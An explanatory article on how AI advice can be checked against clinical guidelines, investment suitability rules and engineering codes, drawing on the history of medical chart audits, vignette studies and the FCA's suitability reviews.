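# Checking AI outputs against clinical guidelines, suitability rules and engineering codes

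## What it means for an AI output to follow a written guideline

Doctors, investment advisers and engineers follow written rules. In a clinical practice guideline, an expert body recommends care for defined groups of patients. Suitability rules require investment advice to fit the client's objectives, knowledge, and willingness and capacity to take risk. Engineering codes, which often have legal force, set limits and methods for designing structures and equipment. The word "guideline" can refer to all of these documents, and "conformity" can mean that an output, such as a piece of advice or a design, matches what the guideline requires or recommends for that case. Medical writers usually prefer "adherence" or "concordance" to "conformity".

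Professionals and the public now ask language models questions that these guidelines govern. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to requests. A hospital that buys such a system, or a regulator that oversees its use, needs a way to check whether the answers follow the guidelines. The difficulty of checking depends a good deal on the form of the rule.

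### A cancer drug, a pension and a steel beam

A doctor asks an AI system which chemotherapy should follow surgery for stage 3 colon cancer, which has reached nearby lymph nodes but not distant organs. Under the colorectal cancer guideline from NICE, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, doctors should offer CAPOX, a combination of capecitabine and oxaliplatin, for 3 months. If CAPOX does not suit the patient, the alternatives are FOLFOX, a different oxaliplatin combination, for 3 to 6 months, or a single drug such as capecitabine for 6 months. The choice depends on the tumour's pathology and the patient's fitness, other illnesses, age and preferences. Capecitabine alone for 6 months may therefore be right for a frail patient with nerve damage but hard to defend for a fit one, while CAPOX for 6 months falls outside the recommendation for both. Six months of chemotherapy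 had been the standard of care before NICE's *Optimal duration of adjuvant chemotherapy for colorectal cancer* (2020) reviewed shorter courses, so a model trained on older text could easily recommend it.

Suppose that Anna Reid, an invented client aged 61, asks an AI adviser how to invest a pension pot of £80,000. She says she is comfortable with risk, but she plans to stop work in three years and has no other savings. A portfolio with 85% in shares matches her stated attitude, but a heavy fall just before retirement would probably do her irreparable harm. An adviser who never learned the last two facts could not know this. The duty here depends on knowing the client, and it does not determine a single right answer. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), a study of AI investment advice, points out that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact allocation for any given person.

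The third case is a steel floor beam that spans 9 metres. The International Building Code, the model code on which most US building law rests, limits the sag of an ordinary floor beam under live load (people and furniture) to 1/360 of the span, here 25 mm. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the sag is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per unit length, L the span, E the stiffness of steel and I a property of the beam's cross-section. Suppose the live load is 10 kN per metre and an AI system proposes a beam with I = 150 million mm⁴. With E at 200,000 N/mm², the sag comes to about 28.5 mm and the beam fails. It would need an I of about 171 million mm⁴ to pass. Anyone who has the load and the drawing can repeat the sum and reach the same verdict.

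Clinical guidelines give graded recommendations that allow exceptions, suitability rules impose a duty that depends on knowing the client, and engineering codes set numerical limits. A checker can rely on calculation alone only for the numerical limits.

### How experts make and grade a clinical guideline

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that an international working group has developed since 2000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. The panel first defines the question by specifying the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, and the outcomes that matter to patients. It classes each outcome as critical, or as important but not critical. Reviewers then search for all relevant studies, estimate the treatment's effect on each outcome, and rate the certainty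 of the evidence, meaning how much confidence the estimate deserves.

Certainty of evidence has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a guideline for relatives of people with thoracic aortic disease, started evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The reviewers lowered a rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence that bore only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, or signs that unwelcome results had not been published. They raised the rating of observational evidence for a large effect, an effect that grew with the dose, or plausible confounding (other differences between the patients) that would, if anything, have hidden the effect.

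The panel decides on a recommendation and its strength only after this. A strong recommendation means that the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, or the reverse, across the patients it is considering. A conditional recommendation (called "weak" in older documents) means that this is probably so, but that many well-informed patients would choose differently. The certainty of the evidence affects the strength of a recommendation but doesn't determine it. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a locally advanced lung cancer. High-quality evidence shows a gain of a few months of life but also more side effects, so a panel may reasonably make only a weak recommendation. Conversely, a panel may strongly recommend vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding into the brain, despite low-quality evidence,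 because the danger is so great. In a newer account of the method, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) reserve strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence for special circumstances.

What counts as following a recommendation depends on its strength. According to the handbook, adherence to a strong recommendation can serve as a performance indicator, but an indicator for a weak one would have to measure whether the options were adequately deliberated. For example, Guideline Central's *Adjuvant Therapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* reproduces an American Society of Clinical Oncology recommendation that patients who are candidates for an oxaliplatin combination may have it for 3 or 6 months, after a discussion of benefits and harms. The panel graded this recommendation as weak, based on low-quality evidence. An AI output that says only "three months" gives a permitted duration but omits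 the discussion, which is most of the recommendation. It would also be a mistake for a test to mark "six months" as wrong.

Some bodies, such as NICE, show the strength of a recommendation through its wording rather than a grade label. NICE guidelines use "offer" where NICE sees clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. Replacing "consider" with "give" when writing a test therefore changes the rule.

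Sometimes a guideline gives no single answer to compare an AI output with. Schünemann and colleagues describe adults with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder, who could choose a transplant that may cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death. A panel may conclude that the only sensible advice is for patient and physician to discuss the choice. Guidelines also change. *Therapy for Stage IV Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Without Driver Alterations* (2026) is a "living" guideline, which its panel updates continually, and the latest search found six new randomised trials. OncoDaily's *2026 ASCO Living Guideline for Stage IV NSCLC* reports that for one group of patients the new version no longer ranks any regimen above the rest. A conformity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the version and date of the guideline.

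Schünemann and colleagues also warn evaluators against applying even strong recommendations by rote, because no guideline can cover every patient's circumstances, and a doctor may have good reason not to follow one.

### What suitability requires

In the United States, the main rule for brokers who advise ordinary investors is *Regulation best interest*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. When a broker makes a recommendation, it must act in the retail customer's best interest and must not put its own interest first. The rule's care obligation has three parts. The broker must understand the product well enough to reasonably believe it could serve at least some retail customers. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation serves this particular customer, given that customer's investment profile. Finally, a series of recommendations must not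 be excessive taken together, even if each looks fine alone. The investment profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, risk tolerance, and anything else the customer discloses.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has an older rule, *2111. Suitability*, with much the same three parts. It covers only customers to whom Regulation Best Interest does not apply, such as institutions. It has no single test for excessive trading and instead lists signs such as the turnover rate and the ratio of costs to equity. A checker who sees one answer at a time cannot apply the part on excessive trading.

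Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires a firm to obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). The more detailed rules on assessing suitability and appropriateness also require a reasonable basis for determining that the transaction meets those objectives and that the client can financially bear the risk.

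The UK has a similar duty for pension savings in chapter 9 of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS 9). The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains this duty to its own reviewers in *Instructions for Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*. The FCA separates a client's attitude to risk, which is an emotional response, from capacity for loss, which is a matter of numbers, and a firm must collect information on both. A firm that lacks the information it needs to assess suitability must not make a recommendation. An AI adviser that never asked Anna Reid about her other savings would therefore breach the rule even if it recommended a cautious portfolio. To comply, it would have to ask her first. How much it must ask is a matter of judgement, since the FCA lets firms that offer limited, "streamlined" advice collect only the information that advice needs.

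### Prescriptive and performance clauses in engineering codes

Some engineering clauses are as easy to check as the beam example suggests. Engineers call a clause prescriptive when it fixes a number, a material or a method. A performance clause states what the structure must achieve and leaves the means to the designer. Both kinds can apply to the same beam. The 1/360 limit is prescriptive, while the American Institute of Steel Construction's specification requires that deflections not impair the serviceability of the structure. Whether a springy floor meets that requirement depends on how the floor is used, since less movement is acceptable in an operating theatre than in a warehouse. The building code also lets an official approve an alternative design that is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes, so a design that misses a prescriptive clause may still be lawful.

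Even the prescriptive part depends on correct inputs. US loading rules assume about three times as much live load in library stacks as in offices, so an AI system that mistook the library for an office could calculate the deflection correctly and still propose a beam far too weak. It would also have to get the beam's strength and connections right, which the deflection limit doesn't cover.

### Four things a check can examine

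In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of medical care, proposed that evaluators could look at structure, process or outcome. Structure is what a provider brings to the work, such as staff, qualifications and equipment. Process is what the provider does for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. The scheme also works for AI if process is split in two. Donabedian's process includes both the recommendation and how the doctor reached it, but a language model can get one right and the other wrong, so it is safer to examine them separately. A model's knowledge of the rule belongs under structure, as a doctor's qualifications do.

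| What the check examines | Colon cancer | Anna Reid's pension | Steel beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rule | Can the model state the recommendation? | Can it list the facts an adviser must obtain? | Can it give the limit? |
| The output | Does the regimen fit the recommendation for this patient? | Does the portfolio fit her objectives and capacity for loss? | Does the proposed beam sag less than 25 mm? |
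| The process behind it | Did nerve damage or frailty affect the choice? | Did it ask about other savings and use the answer? | Did it assume the right load? |
| The result | Does the cancer return? | Can she retire as planned? | Does the floor serve its users for decades? |

It is easier to test whether a model knows a guideline than whether its output follows it, but the first is a poor indicator of the second. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and built a conversation around each. They asked eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, to identify the recommendation present in a conversation and, as a separate task, to continue a conversation in a way that followed it. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, identified 79.4% of the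 recommendations and GPT-5 identified 79.5%, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equal. On the second task, Llama 3 8B followed 21.8% of the recommendations and GPT-5 followed 63.2%. Newer models may well score higher on both tasks, but the two scores would still measure different things.

The output can also mislead. Ross and Lo found that, among client facts, self-reported risk tolerance was the dominant influence on the portfolios that several GPT models recommended. Such a model will give many clients a defensible portfolio but will fail clients like Anna Reid, whose willingness to take risk differs from her ability to bear it. A reader of one answer may not notice, because the explanation can mention her age and savings even if they had little effect on the recommendation. Changing one fact and running the case again shows whether that fact affects the advice.

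Guidelines exist to improve results, but a single result is weak evidence of whether a decision was good, because a suitable portfolio can lose money and the right drug can fail. The FCA therefore tells its reviewers to judge advice by what a competent firm should have known at the time. Results become informative over many cases, but gathering them takes years in cancer care and longer for buildings.

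### Testing a model and testing a product

Most published studies test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, so that different models are given the same questions. A test case is a patient, client or design problem given to the model. Hospitals and advice firms usually use a product built around a model rather than the model alone. The product has standing instructions (the prompt) that the user may never see. It often also has retrieval, in which software fetches passages from a chosen collection, such as the current guideline, and gives them to the model with the question. A professional may also review the answer before anyone acts on it.

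Each addition to a model can make its outputs follow a guideline more or less closely. When Ross and Lo made their four models search the web before giving advice, all four produced more diversified portfolios, and three also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Retrieval can supply the right guideline or an outdated one. A reviewer can catch a bad recommendation or approve it, and checking only the approved version doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed. A model's benchmark score is therefore useful evidence about a product built on it, but it doesn't replace testing the product, and a new prompt or model version is a reason to test again.

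A conformance score comes from a sample of cases, and a confidence interval shows how much chance in the sampling could have shifted it. The method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If 90 of 100 outputs conform, the interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. If 900 of 1,000 conform, it narrows to between 88% and 92%. Even with a perfect score on 100 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would affect many patients in a large hospital. The interval does not account for grading errors or for test cases that are tidier than real ones.

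Who can run these checks depends on access. The developer that trains the model can test it before release but does not see every product that others build on it. The deployer (the hospital, advice firm or engineering practice that uses a product) has the prompts, the case records and the reviewer's corrections. Professional bodies wrote many of the guidelines and are best placed to interpret ambiguous clauses. Regulators can demand records and impose penalties, but they usually see only a small sample, and they see it late. In US investment advice, the law puts the first burden on the deployer: Regulation Best Interest requires a brokerage firm to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance. MiFID II goes further by requiring firms to show, on request, that the people who give advice have the necessary knowledge and competence. That clause applies to "natural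 persons", so it does not cover language models.

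## How doctors' adherence to guidelines has been audited

Health researchers were checking doctors' decisions against written standards long before language models gave medical advice, and tests of medical AI reuse much of their method. The first audits had no guidelines to work from. In the 1910s Ernest Codman, a surgeon in Boston, tracked outcomes by keeping an "end-result" card on every patient and following up to find out whether treatment had worked and, if not, why. Hospitals later relied heavily on peer review, in which an experienced doctor reads a colleague's case notes and decides whether the care was good. This is a kind of file review, an audit in which a trained reviewer judges a decision from the records about it. In peer review the reviewer also supplies the standard, and according to *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), the major drawback is that reviewers often disagree.

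Researchers responded by writing the standard down as explicit indicators, each of which specifies a group of patients and the care they should receive. For example, patients with heart failure whose main pumping chamber ejects less than 40% of its blood at each beat should receive an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug. The reviewer then checks whether the patient belonged to the group and whether they got the drug.

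### How far reviewers disagree

Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, tested how much explicit criteria help reviewers agree. At nine English hospitals, 38 reviewers read 692 sets of case notes for patients with heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each reviewer first rated the care using their own judgement, then checked the same notes against more than 30 criteria drawn largely from national guidelines. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two reviewers from the same profession scored between 0.46 and 0.52 when they used their own judgement. With explicit criteria, agreement rose to 0.61 for non-clinical audit staff and 0.88 for doctors. Reviewers from different professions barely agreed when they judged the same notes without criteria.

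The average scores were still similar under both methods, at 70% to 79%. A panel of reviewers can therefore produce a believable average even when its verdicts on individual cases are unreliable. Such an average may be good enough for comparing two hospitals, but not for deciding which of an AI system's answers were wrong.

Other comparisons also found that reviewers often disagree about the same records. Across 26 papers in which two or three raters judged the same records, the average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, and it was higher where raters had explicit criteria. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US research, describes nurses and physicians who looked for quality problems in the same hospital cases. For some types of case, nurses confirmed a problem that physicians did not in up to 52% of cases, and physicians confirmed one that nurses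 did not in up to 31%.

A reviewer who checks cases against a list of explicit criteria may miss an error that nobody thought to include. Some auditors therefore use the checklist to find suspect cases and then have a doctor read those in full. However, a doctor who knows that a case looked suspicious may judge it more harshly.

### The RAND study of 2003

By the late 1990s there were many small audits but no overall picture. In *Taking the Pulse of Health Care in America* (1999), Schuster, McGlynn and Brook summarised 48 articles and estimated that Americans received about half of recommended preventive care and about two-thirds of the care they needed for acute or chronic conditions. These were rough averages, because the articles covered different populations and periods and used different methods. RAND, the US research organisation where the three worked, then ran a single large audit.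 *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) describes its methods.

RAND's staff physicians began with the leading causes of illness, death and health care use. For each condition, they read the national guidelines and the medical literature and proposed indicators for screening, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. They mostly chose indicators that measured processes rather than outcomes, because clinicians control processes most directly and because comparing outcomes fairly requires adjusting for how sick the patients were. Four panels of nine experts, nominated by the specialty societies, then rated each indicator's validity from 1 to 9. RAND kept those with a median rating of at least 7. The study used 439 indicators, covering 30 conditions and preventive care.

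To find patients, the team telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2000. It asked about their health, listed every provider they had seen in the previous two years and asked for consent to copy their medical records. The analysis included 6,712 (37%) of the 17,937 eligible adults.

Twenty registered nurses read the records. Each had trained for two weeks and passed a test on a complex standard chart. Software guided them through the relevant questions and did some of the classification, such as deciding whether a set of readings amounted to high blood pressure. Reviewing one provider's chart for one patient took 50 minutes on average. For a random 4% of patients, the team had the charts read again. Agreement between the two readings, measured by kappa, was 0.83 on whether the patient had the condition, 0.76 on whether an indicator applied and 0.80 on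 whether the care met it.

The score itself is simple:

score = occasions on which patients received the recommended care ÷ occasions on which it was due

The way occasions were counted depended on the indicator. A flu vaccination counted once per patient, and any provider could have given it. Recording whether the patient smoked counted once for each provider who should have recorded it. Follow-up after a hospital stay for asthma counted once per stay. Patients contributed 16 occasions on average, though one contributed 304.

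Overall, patients received 54.9% of recommended care (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 55.5%). The figures for preventive, acute and chronic care were all within two percentage points of that. The share varied far more by condition, from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. It also varied widely by type of task, with patients receiving 68.6% of recommended medication but only 18.3% of recommended counselling and education. Underuse was much more common than overuse. Patients did not receive 46.3% of the care that indicators of underuse called for, while the failure rate on indicators of overuse, meaning care that was unnecessary and potentially harmful, was 11.3%.

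### What 54.9% does not show

The interval is narrow because nearly 99,000 occasions were scored, but it doesn't account for the 63% of eligible adults who were not in the analysis. McGlynn and colleagues adjusted for known differences between participants and non-participants, but still thought the result was probably biased in a direction they could not determine.

Incomplete records were a bigger problem. Only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination noted in any chart, but 85% said they had received one. The team used interview answers to fill such gaps for only a small share of indicators. It estimated that another way of collecting the data might have raised the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

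The overall figure also depends on what the researchers chose to count. Preventive care accounted for 56% of the occasions. Headache accounted for 8,125 occasions and hip fracture for 167, so headache care had almost 50 times the influence on the total. After a heart attack, 39% of suitable patients did not get aspirin, but each of these omissions lowered the figure only as much as a missing note about smoking, so the average is a poor guide to how much harm the omissions did.

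Some evidence suggests that the omissions mattered. *The First National Report Card on Quality of Health Care in America* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of vulnerable older patients that used similar indicators. In the group that had received 44% of recommended care on average, 28% died within three years, compared with 18% in the group that had received about 62%. Patients who get less care may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing care caused the deaths.

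The score also does not show why a doctor did not provide recommended care. The eligibility rules removed some patients for whom the care was unsuitable, but no list of exclusions is complete. British general practice later adopted exception reporting, which lets a doctor record a reason for leaving a patient out of an indicator.

### Later audits in Australia and the United States

Australian researchers adapted the RAND method in a series of studies called CareTrack. In the first, *CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012), nurses read adults' records on site. *Quality of Health Care for Children in Australia, 2012-2013* (Braithwaite, Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) covered 17 childhood conditions, and *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) covered older people in residential care.

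| Audit | Period of care | Indicators | People | Recommended care delivered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (McGlynn and colleagues) | Late 1990s to 2000 | 439 | 6,712 | 54.9% (54.3–55.5) |
| Australian adults (Runciman and colleagues) | 2009–2010 | 522 | 1,154 | 57% (54–60) |
| Australian children (Braithwaite and colleagues) | 2012–2013 | 479 | 6,689 | 59.8% (57.5–62.0) |
| Australian long-term care (Hibbert and colleagues) | March–May 2021 | 236 | 294 | 53.2% (48.6–57.7) |

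Two other US audits fall on either side of this range. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a 2007 study of American children that put adherence at 47%. RAND researchers found that patients of the Veterans Affairs health system received about two-thirds of recommended care. That system had electronic records, reminders at the point of care, routine measurement and financial incentives, so it's hard to say which of them helped.

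The audits used different indicators for different patients, so their similar overall rates don't show that doctors everywhere follow guidelines a little over half the time. Adherence also varied much more within each audit than between audits. Among Australian providers with more than 300 scored encounters each, it ranged from 32% to 86%.

The Australian studies also show how much an audit depends on the way its indicators are built. For the children's study, the team extracted 1,266 recommendations from 99 guidelines and discarded 322 at the start because they used weak wording such as "may" or "could", described no action, or concerned things that nobody writes down. Expert reviewers removed many more. Of the 479 indicators that remained, 74.3% came from recommendations that the guideline had not graded for strength or evidence. In the adult study, the researchers sent draft indicators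 to 319 experts and only 45 replied. None of the 69 people approached as general practitioners replied, although general practices supplied about two-thirds of the encounters. *A dog walking on its hind legs?*, a commentary on the adult study, applauds the attempt but expresses doubt that clinicians could ever reach consensus on indicators with little evidence behind them.

Reviewers also disagreed when they used explicit criteria. When the adult study's trainer rechecked a sample of records, agreement (kappa) was 0.87 on whether the patient had the condition but only 0.50 on whether the care met the indicator. Runciman and colleagues blame inconsistent records and poor handwriting. Four recurring situations caused 40% of the discrepancies. In one, some nurses assumed that a patient who had received treatment to prevent blood clots must have had a risk assessment first, though the record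 contained none. A clearer instruction might have prevented that disagreement.

### Records, vignettes and actors

An auditor who distrusts records has two main alternatives, vignettes and standardized patients. A vignette is a written or computerised case that the doctor works through. A standardized patient is a trained actor who visits the clinic unannounced, presents a set of symptoms and reports afterwards what the doctor did. Most tests of medical AI use vignettes, so it matters how well vignettes predict real practice.

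In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), John Peabody and colleagues compared all three methods on the same doctors. They randomly chose 20 doctors at two Veterans Affairs centres and sent them actors playing eight cases, covering four common conditions. They used the same criteria to score the actors' reports, the records of those visits and the doctors' answers to vignettes of matching cases. The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria according to the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records.

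A larger experiment gave almost the same gaps. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes how Peabody's team tested 116 doctors at four sites, some with actors, some with computerised vignettes and some with both. The scores were 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% from records. The three methods ranked in the same order at every site, for every case and at every level of training. In related work, Peabody's team found that records included a patient's second diagnosis only 27% of the time.

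These results are good evidence that vignettes can estimate the quality of care a group of doctors gives, at far lower cost than actors. They are weaker evidence about any one doctor, because errors in both directions can cancel out in an average. The actors' reports can also be wrong. McGlynn and colleagues cite a study that checked actors' reports against audio recordings. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the actor reported care that the recording did not confirm, so the true score is probably somewhat below the actors' figure. The doctors in the 2004 experiment also knew that actors might come during the year, which may have made them more careful.

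In Peabody's computerised vignettes, the doctor took a history, examined the patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment, in the same order as in a real visit, and received a score for each stage. Many AI test cases give the model the history, findings and diagnosis in one paragraph and ask only for the treatment. Peabody's validation doesn't cover these cases, because they leave out the stages where a doctor has to discover what matters.

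### Whether audit changes what doctors do

Auditors usually hope that doctors who see their scores will improve. Researchers have tested this in an unusually large number of randomised trials. The current version (2026) of Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 trials found in searches up to June 2020. In most of them, physicians received feedback, often together with training or reminders.

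The typical effect is small. Across 558 measures of practice in 177 trials, the median improvement over the control group was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the measures showed no improvement or a decline. A meta-analysis weighted toward larger trials found an average gain of 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.2. A gain of that size would raise the RAND result from 54.9% to about 61%.

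Feedback seems to work better when doctors start from a low score, see their own results instead of their team's, are compared with top performers, or receive a specific plan for improvement. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the average effect.

Feedback may also fail to improve the care that most needs it. In *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, institutions received their own audit results beside a benchmark, but the indicators with the most room for improvement did not improve significantly. Earlier research suggests possible reasons, as some professionals thought the score was high enough, and others did not regard the indicator as important or thought improvement was infeasible. The effect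 of feedback aimed at stopping unnecessary care is also uncertain. In *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, six studies together suggested a slight reduction in such care, but the interval around the estimate extended to no effect.

### Which parts of the method carry over to AI

Indicators for testing AI can be built in almost the same way as those for auditing doctors. An AI test also needs a rule for which cases each indicator applies to, experts who agree that the indicator is valid, and a second reading of a sample of verdicts. A model's results need to be broken down by condition and task, as doctors' do, because average adherence of 55% could hide adherence of 10% for alcohol dependence.

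Some of the worst problems in auditing doctors are easier to handle when auditing AI systems. A deployer that stores every exchange has a complete record of what the system recommended, so it doesn't have to guess whether a missing note means that no advice was given. If it has the right to use the data, it can draw a random sample without losing most of it to refusals. It can also give a model the same case many times without earlier attempts affecting the answer, provided each run starts afresh. Auditors still need the medical record to find out what the doctor or patient did next, because the stored exchange doesn't include it.

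An AI test built from the indicators in the Australian children's study would need many more cases where the right answer is to do nothing. Of the study's 479 indicators, 430 concerned underuse and 49 overuse. That balance suits an audit of busy doctors, who mostly fail by leaving things out, but a language model can easily add another test or referral to its answer. If every indicator counted equally, a system that recommended everything on the list, including antibiotics for croup, could score close to 90%, well above the 59.8% for children's actual care.

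Doctors' scores are not a suitable pass mark for AI. GPT-5's 63.2% in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 54.9% that RAND found, because RAND measured the care patients received, mostly from incomplete records, while the benchmark measured what a model wrote in constructed conversations. In Peabody's study, changing only the method of measurement moved doctors' scores by about 10 points. A fair comparison would give doctors and the model the same cases and grade both by the same criteria.

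The 5-point gap between vignettes and actors may not hold for a language model. A deployer could measure the model's gap by running the same cases twice, once as a written test and once through the live product without marking them as tests.

A model's errors also spread differently from doctors' errors. In the 2004 experiment, quality varied more within institutions than between them, and different doctors struggled with different cases. A patient whose doctor is weak on depression may therefore find a better one in the same institution. If a hospital uses one model throughout, every patient with the same presentation is exposed to the same weakness, as are patients at any other hospital that uses the model. A doctor may respond to a poor score by practising differently, but feedback on a model has to go to its developer or deployer, who must change the training, the prompt or the retrieved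 guideline.

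## How regulators audit the suitability of investment advice

Financial regulators audit advice mainly by reviewing files, as RAND's nurses did for medical care, but regulators get the files much more easily. In its 2016 audit of UK advice firms, the FCA asked for 1,166 client files and received all but one, according to *Freedom of Information* (2017), the FCA's reply to a request for details of the audit.

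### The FCA's 2017 suitability review

*The Assessing Suitability Review* (FCA, 2017) estimated how much of the pension and investment advice that UK firms gave in 2015 was suitable. With help from an independent statistician, the FCA divided firms into groups (strata) by size and chose firms at random within each group. Each chosen firm sent a register of its advice, and a random number generator picked the files. Most firms supplied one file, but 31 firms with a larger share of the market supplied five or more. The sample contained 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms.

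The FCA aimed for a 95% confidence interval of 3 percentage points either side of the result for the whole sector. It also wanted usable results for advice on investments, on building up a pension and on drawing a retirement income, so it sampled roughly equal numbers of each. It then weighted the results to match how often firms give each kind of advice. The suitability rates were 94.8% for investments, 89.6% for building up a pension and 90.9% for drawing a retirement income, which average 91.8%. The weighted figure for the sector was higher because investment advice is more common.

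The weighted share of suitable advice was 93.1%, with an interval of 91.2% to 94.7%. Another 4.3% was unsuitable and 2.5% was unclear. The problems tended to be portfolios that did not match the risk a client was willing or able to take, and switches that gave up valuable guarantees or added costs without good reason.

A file was unclear if it held too little information for the assessor to judge the advice. The FCA treats an unclear file as a breach because firms must take reasonable steps to ensure that advice suits the client, and a firm without an adequate record of the client cannot show that it did. The client may still have received a good product. About 7% of the advice broke the suitability rules, but in more than a third of those cases the assessors could not tell whether the client had been badly advised.

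Disclosure was far worse in the same files, with only 52.9% acceptable. Disclosure covers what firms must tell clients about their services, charges, products and the reasons for their advice. The most common fault was in the initial general description of charges, where firms quoted very wide ranges or gave an hourly rate without estimating the hours. Only six files gave the client no information about cost. A single fault in any area failed the whole file, which makes disclosure look worse overall than the results for its separate parts do. Those pass rates ranged from 60.5% to 94.7% and averaged about 83%.

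The interval for disclosure, 49.0% to 56.8%, was wider than the FCA had aimed for. With a simple random sample, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of files that pass and n is the number of files. For disclosure this gives 2.9 points, but the reported margin was 3.9. Weighting probably explains most of the difference, because it makes some files count more than others. The sample was about as informative as a simple random sample of 630 files. Anyone who tests an AI adviser on extra cases from rare groups of clients, then weights the results back to the real mix, will lose precision in the same way.

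Before finalising the results, the FCA sent its findings to the firms and asked them to point out factual errors. It received comments from 119 firms and changed its findings for 35. Firms with a clean result had little reason to comment, so the corrections probably raised the pass rate more often than they lowered it.

### What became of the repeat

The FCA planned to repeat the review in 2019, using advice from 2018, to see what had changed. Regulation Tomorrow reported that in January 2020 the FCA announced a narrower version, which covered only retirement income advice and would use a representative sample, with a report due that year. According to Angeloni (2021), in *FCA abandons second advice suitability review*, the FCA sent 125 letters to firms. The FCA paused the work in April 2020 because of the pandemic and dropped it in 2021 in favour of other priorities, including advice on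 transfers out of defined benefit pensions.

The closest successor is the FCA's *Retirement income advice thematic review* (2024). The FCA obtained 100 files from 24 firms, but did not select them at random and warns that the results do not represent the market. It set aside 23 files, mostly because they were out of scope, and could not review another ten because key documents were missing. Of the 67 files it assessed, 45 contained suitable advice, 7 raised concerns and 15 had serious gaps in the information about the client.

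The pass rate depends heavily on how the gaps are counted. It is 87% for the 52 files that the assessors could fully judge, 67% if the 15 files with gaps count as failures, and 58% if the ten files with missing documents also count as failures.

In 2025 the FCA reported that 22 large firms had delivered about 83% of the regular suitability reviews they owed to clients. That figure came from the firms' own data and shows only that the reviews took place. It does not replace the 93.1% figure for suitable advice, which describes advice from 2015 and comes from a review that the FCA now labels historical.

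### How an assessor works through a file

FCA assessors record their work in a spreadsheet called the Investment Advice Assessment Tool. It covers investment advice and pension switches. The FCA has also published a similar tool for retirement income advice, which firms can use to check their own advice. Suppose a firm put 85% of Anna Reid's pension in shares and an assessor opens her file.

The assessor first checks the information the firm gathered, using up to eight questions. These cover essential facts about the client, objectives, risk profile, knowledge and experience, spending and finances, any product the client is giving up, and the product proposed. If the firm recorded that a client was comfortable with risk but not how much she could afford to lose, the assessor must answer "no" to the question on risk profile. Other gaps call for judgement. An empty box for "other assets" may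 simply mean that a client on a modest income has none, but this is less likely if the file shows plenty of spare income. If the missing facts matter, the assessor rates the file non-compliant and stops the assessment. If they don't, perhaps because the client is terminally ill, the assessor can note the gap and continue.

If the information is sufficient, the assessor looks for ten signs of unsuitable advice, including excessive charges, an avoidable tax bill, a solution that doesn't fit the client's timescale, and the loss of valuable guarantees. Willingness and ability to take risk are separate items, so Anna's portfolio would pass the first and fail the second. The FCA tells assessors not to accept a signature alone as proof of compliance, so a signed form saying that she understood the risk would not be enough. Assessors also may not use hindsight, so a later rise in share prices would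 not help the firm.

After a single "yes" answer, the spreadsheet shows a suggested rating of "potentially unsuitable", but the assessor decides whether the firm more likely than not failed to comply. Other facts in the file can outweigh a warning sign. The assessor must also record the evidence in enough detail for a second reviewer to form a view without going back to the file.

The next stage applies only to an "insistent client", who rejects the firm's recommendation and asks it to arrange something else. If the firm had recommended a cautious portfolio and Anna had demanded shares, the firm should have explained the risks and why it did not recommend them. It should also have obtained her acknowledgement, in her own words where possible. A ticked box would probably not be enough.

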